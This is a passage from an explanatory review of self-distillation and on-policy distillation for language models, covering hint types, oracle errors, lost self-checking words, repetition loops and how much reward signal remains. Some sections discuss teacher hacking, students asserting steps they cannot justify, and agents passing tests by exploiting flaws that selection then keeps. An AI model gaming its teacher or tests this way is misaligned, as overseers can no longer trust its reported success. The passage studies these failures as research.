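*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with much shorter hints. One hint named a strategy, another described the problem without suggesting a method, and the shortest, at about 18 tokens, gave only the type of problem. The table shows average competition scores as percentages.

| What the oracle saw | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
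|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Description of the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Type of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Most differences between the trained students are at most a point or two, and the scores are the best from single runs. But giving the oracle only the type of problem produced nearly all of the improvement at the smallest size, and more improvement than the full solution at the other two. That hint is eighteen tokens long, too short to contain a worked solution, which fits the evidence that most of the gain comes from something else. The full solution also changed the oracle's predictions most at every size, so a designer can't choose the best hint by finding the largest disagreement between oracle and student.

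Detailed information was more useful to the agents that Penaloza and colleagues trained. These models failed most tasks without help, in either role, so they had less hidden ability for training to bring out.

### When the oracle prefers the wrong token

A token is valuable to the student if it makes a correct answer more likely when the student writes the rest. The oracle's probabilities instead measure how likely a model that has read the solution is to write that token next. The Tiger-Treasure problem has a similar difference between copied values and real ones.

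Qiu and Agarwal found that seeing the solution clearly made the oracle better at solving problems. On problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts, the oracle succeeded 41 to 64 per cent of the time with the solution and at most 3 per cent without it. When the oracle had to continue from a student's mistake, the solution raised its success rate by 22 to 26 percentage points.

However, the oracle was poor at recognising mistakes. When the researchers asked whether a piece of student work was correct so far, it rejected only 13 to 26 per cent of the pieces that contained an error. It probably recovered from mistakes by using the solution to solve the problem again, without identifying the error.

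They then went back to points just before a mistake and had the student write four short continuations. They compared the student's most probable continuation with the one the oracle favoured most relative to the student. Choosing the latter raised the rate of correct answers from 57.4 to 63.1 per cent for the smallest model. It made no reliable difference for the other two models, where the rate went from 73.7 to 74.3 per cent and from 80.5 to 79.3 per cent.

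Some of the oracle's suggestions were valuable. In 135 cases with the medium-sized model, choosing with hindsight between the student's preferred token and the training target's would have added about 11 points. But a critic trained to make that choice in advance did no better than chance.

### Lost second thoughts

People who work on a hard problem often stop to check a step or try another approach. Reasoning models do something similar, and they often mark it with words such as "wait" or "but". An oracle that has read the solution has little reason to write these words, just as the oracle that knows where the tiger is never looks for it.

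Before any training, Zhang and colleagues found that all six kinds of reference lowered the average probability of such words where the student had used them. Their work follows up a study of thinking models by Kaur and colleagues, who had proposed that losing these words explains why self-distillation can damage a model that thinks at length. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the damage. The same problems and references that had improved the student made it worse when it practised with thinking on.

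Their evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. The references lowered the probability of these words just as consistently when the student practised with thinking off, yet that student improved. Weakening the loss at these words barely changed how often the student used them. The long answers also differed in that the loss covered only their opening.

A student might also learn to write as if it had seen the answer. Penaloza and colleagues found during training that the oracle and student disagreed strongly over a few words that refer to the privileged information, such as "hint". Penalizing how often these words appeared made little difference to the final success rate. However, success rates would not reveal a student that refers to a hint it never received, unless the habit also led to wrong answers. In the audit by Qiu and Agarwal, a third of the oracle's newly correct answers to hard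 problems closely reproduced the solution and fewer than half gave a complete derivation of their own, so a student that copies such an oracle is learning to assert steps it can't justify.

### Teacher hacking

Many recent language models are trained with a separate, larger model as the oracle, and this oracle has no privileged information. It only approximates the designer's goal, so a student can imitate it more closely while moving further from that goal. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) named this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*.

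To measure teacher hacking, Tiapkin and colleagues needed a goal they could compute, so they used one language model as the ground truth. They trained a second model, the teacher, to imitate it imperfectly, and trained a student to imitate the teacher. Teacher hacking occurred when the student learned from a fixed set of texts, and they could detect it from the point where the training curve departed from its usual smooth shape. Generating new texts during training largely prevented it, and they identify the variety of the data as the main reason.

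Training on new texts is not enough if the student writes them badly. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained students on their own answers, with a larger model as the oracle. The share of answers that got stuck in a loop (one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times) rose from 16.8 to 48.4 per cent.

The oracle gave almost no signal against repetition, because it predicts the next token from the text so far, and after a dozen repetitions the most likely continuation is another one. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between oracle and student by a factor of 63. When the researchers had the oracle continue such texts, it continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases.

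A low average loss per token doesn't bring the guarantee that held for a student close to its oracle, because that guarantee depends on the divergence summed over every token in the answer. Suppose a student writes 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.1, then repeats one sentence for another 19,500 tokens at 0.0004 each. The average over the whole answer falls to 0.003, but the sum rises from 50 to about 58. Even a sum of 2 is too large for the guarantee to hold, and a 1,000-token answer reaches that with an average of only 0.002 per token.

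As a remedy, Yu and colleagues train the student only where it disagrees most with the oracle, and they limit the size of each correction. They also raise the probability of tokens that the oracle prefers but the student almost never writes. In their hardest case, these changes raised accuracy from 6.9 to 20.2 per cent and cut the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

An oracle's errors also last longer if a designer saves its labels to reduce costs. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a method that collects the student's answers and the oracle's scores once, then reuses them throughout training. Results improved by up to 2.7 points when answers the student probably couldn't learn from got less weight.

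### How much of the reward is left

In mathematics, self-distillation can work without a reward in the loss, but someone has to check that the worked solutions are correct. GRPO uses the same check as its reward. Imitation moves it from training to data preparation.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) makes the selection part of training. The model answers a question several times, and a program checks the answers. The shortest correct answer goes into the oracle's prompt, and the oracle then labels the opening of the longest wrong one. The method therefore needs no worked solutions. The weight of this loss is proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are, so the method learns nothing from a question that the model always fails. The method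 also keeps the GRPO reward. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 65.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 for GRPO alone and 64.8 for self-distillation from worked solutions. The smaller models scored higher with self-distillation from worked solutions.

An oracle whose only advantage is its thinking mode needs neither a reward nor a correct answer, which makes it the most complete replacement for reward in these studies. But it mainly brings out what the model can already do, and even that transfers only partly to the student. Qiu and Agarwal trained students for 16 passes over questions that the model had failed 16 times out of 16 with thinking off. Afterwards, the students succeeded 3 to 7 per cent of the time with thinking off and 62 to 78 per cent with thinking on. The sets had only 11 to 60 questions, so the students had few updates to learn from.

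Training agents this way still uses the reward twice, once to select the transcripts and again in the training objective. Selection can also let exploits through. Suppose 16 per cent of a strong model's attempts pass a test legitimately, 4 per cent pass by exploiting a flaw in it, and the rest fail. Exploits then make up a fifth of the passing transcripts. Keeping only the shortest passing transcript for each task, as Penaloza and colleagues did, would raise that share if cheating takes fewer steps than doing the work.

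Even so, a flawed test does less harm as a filter than as a reward, because a filter can only pass on exploits the stronger model already used.
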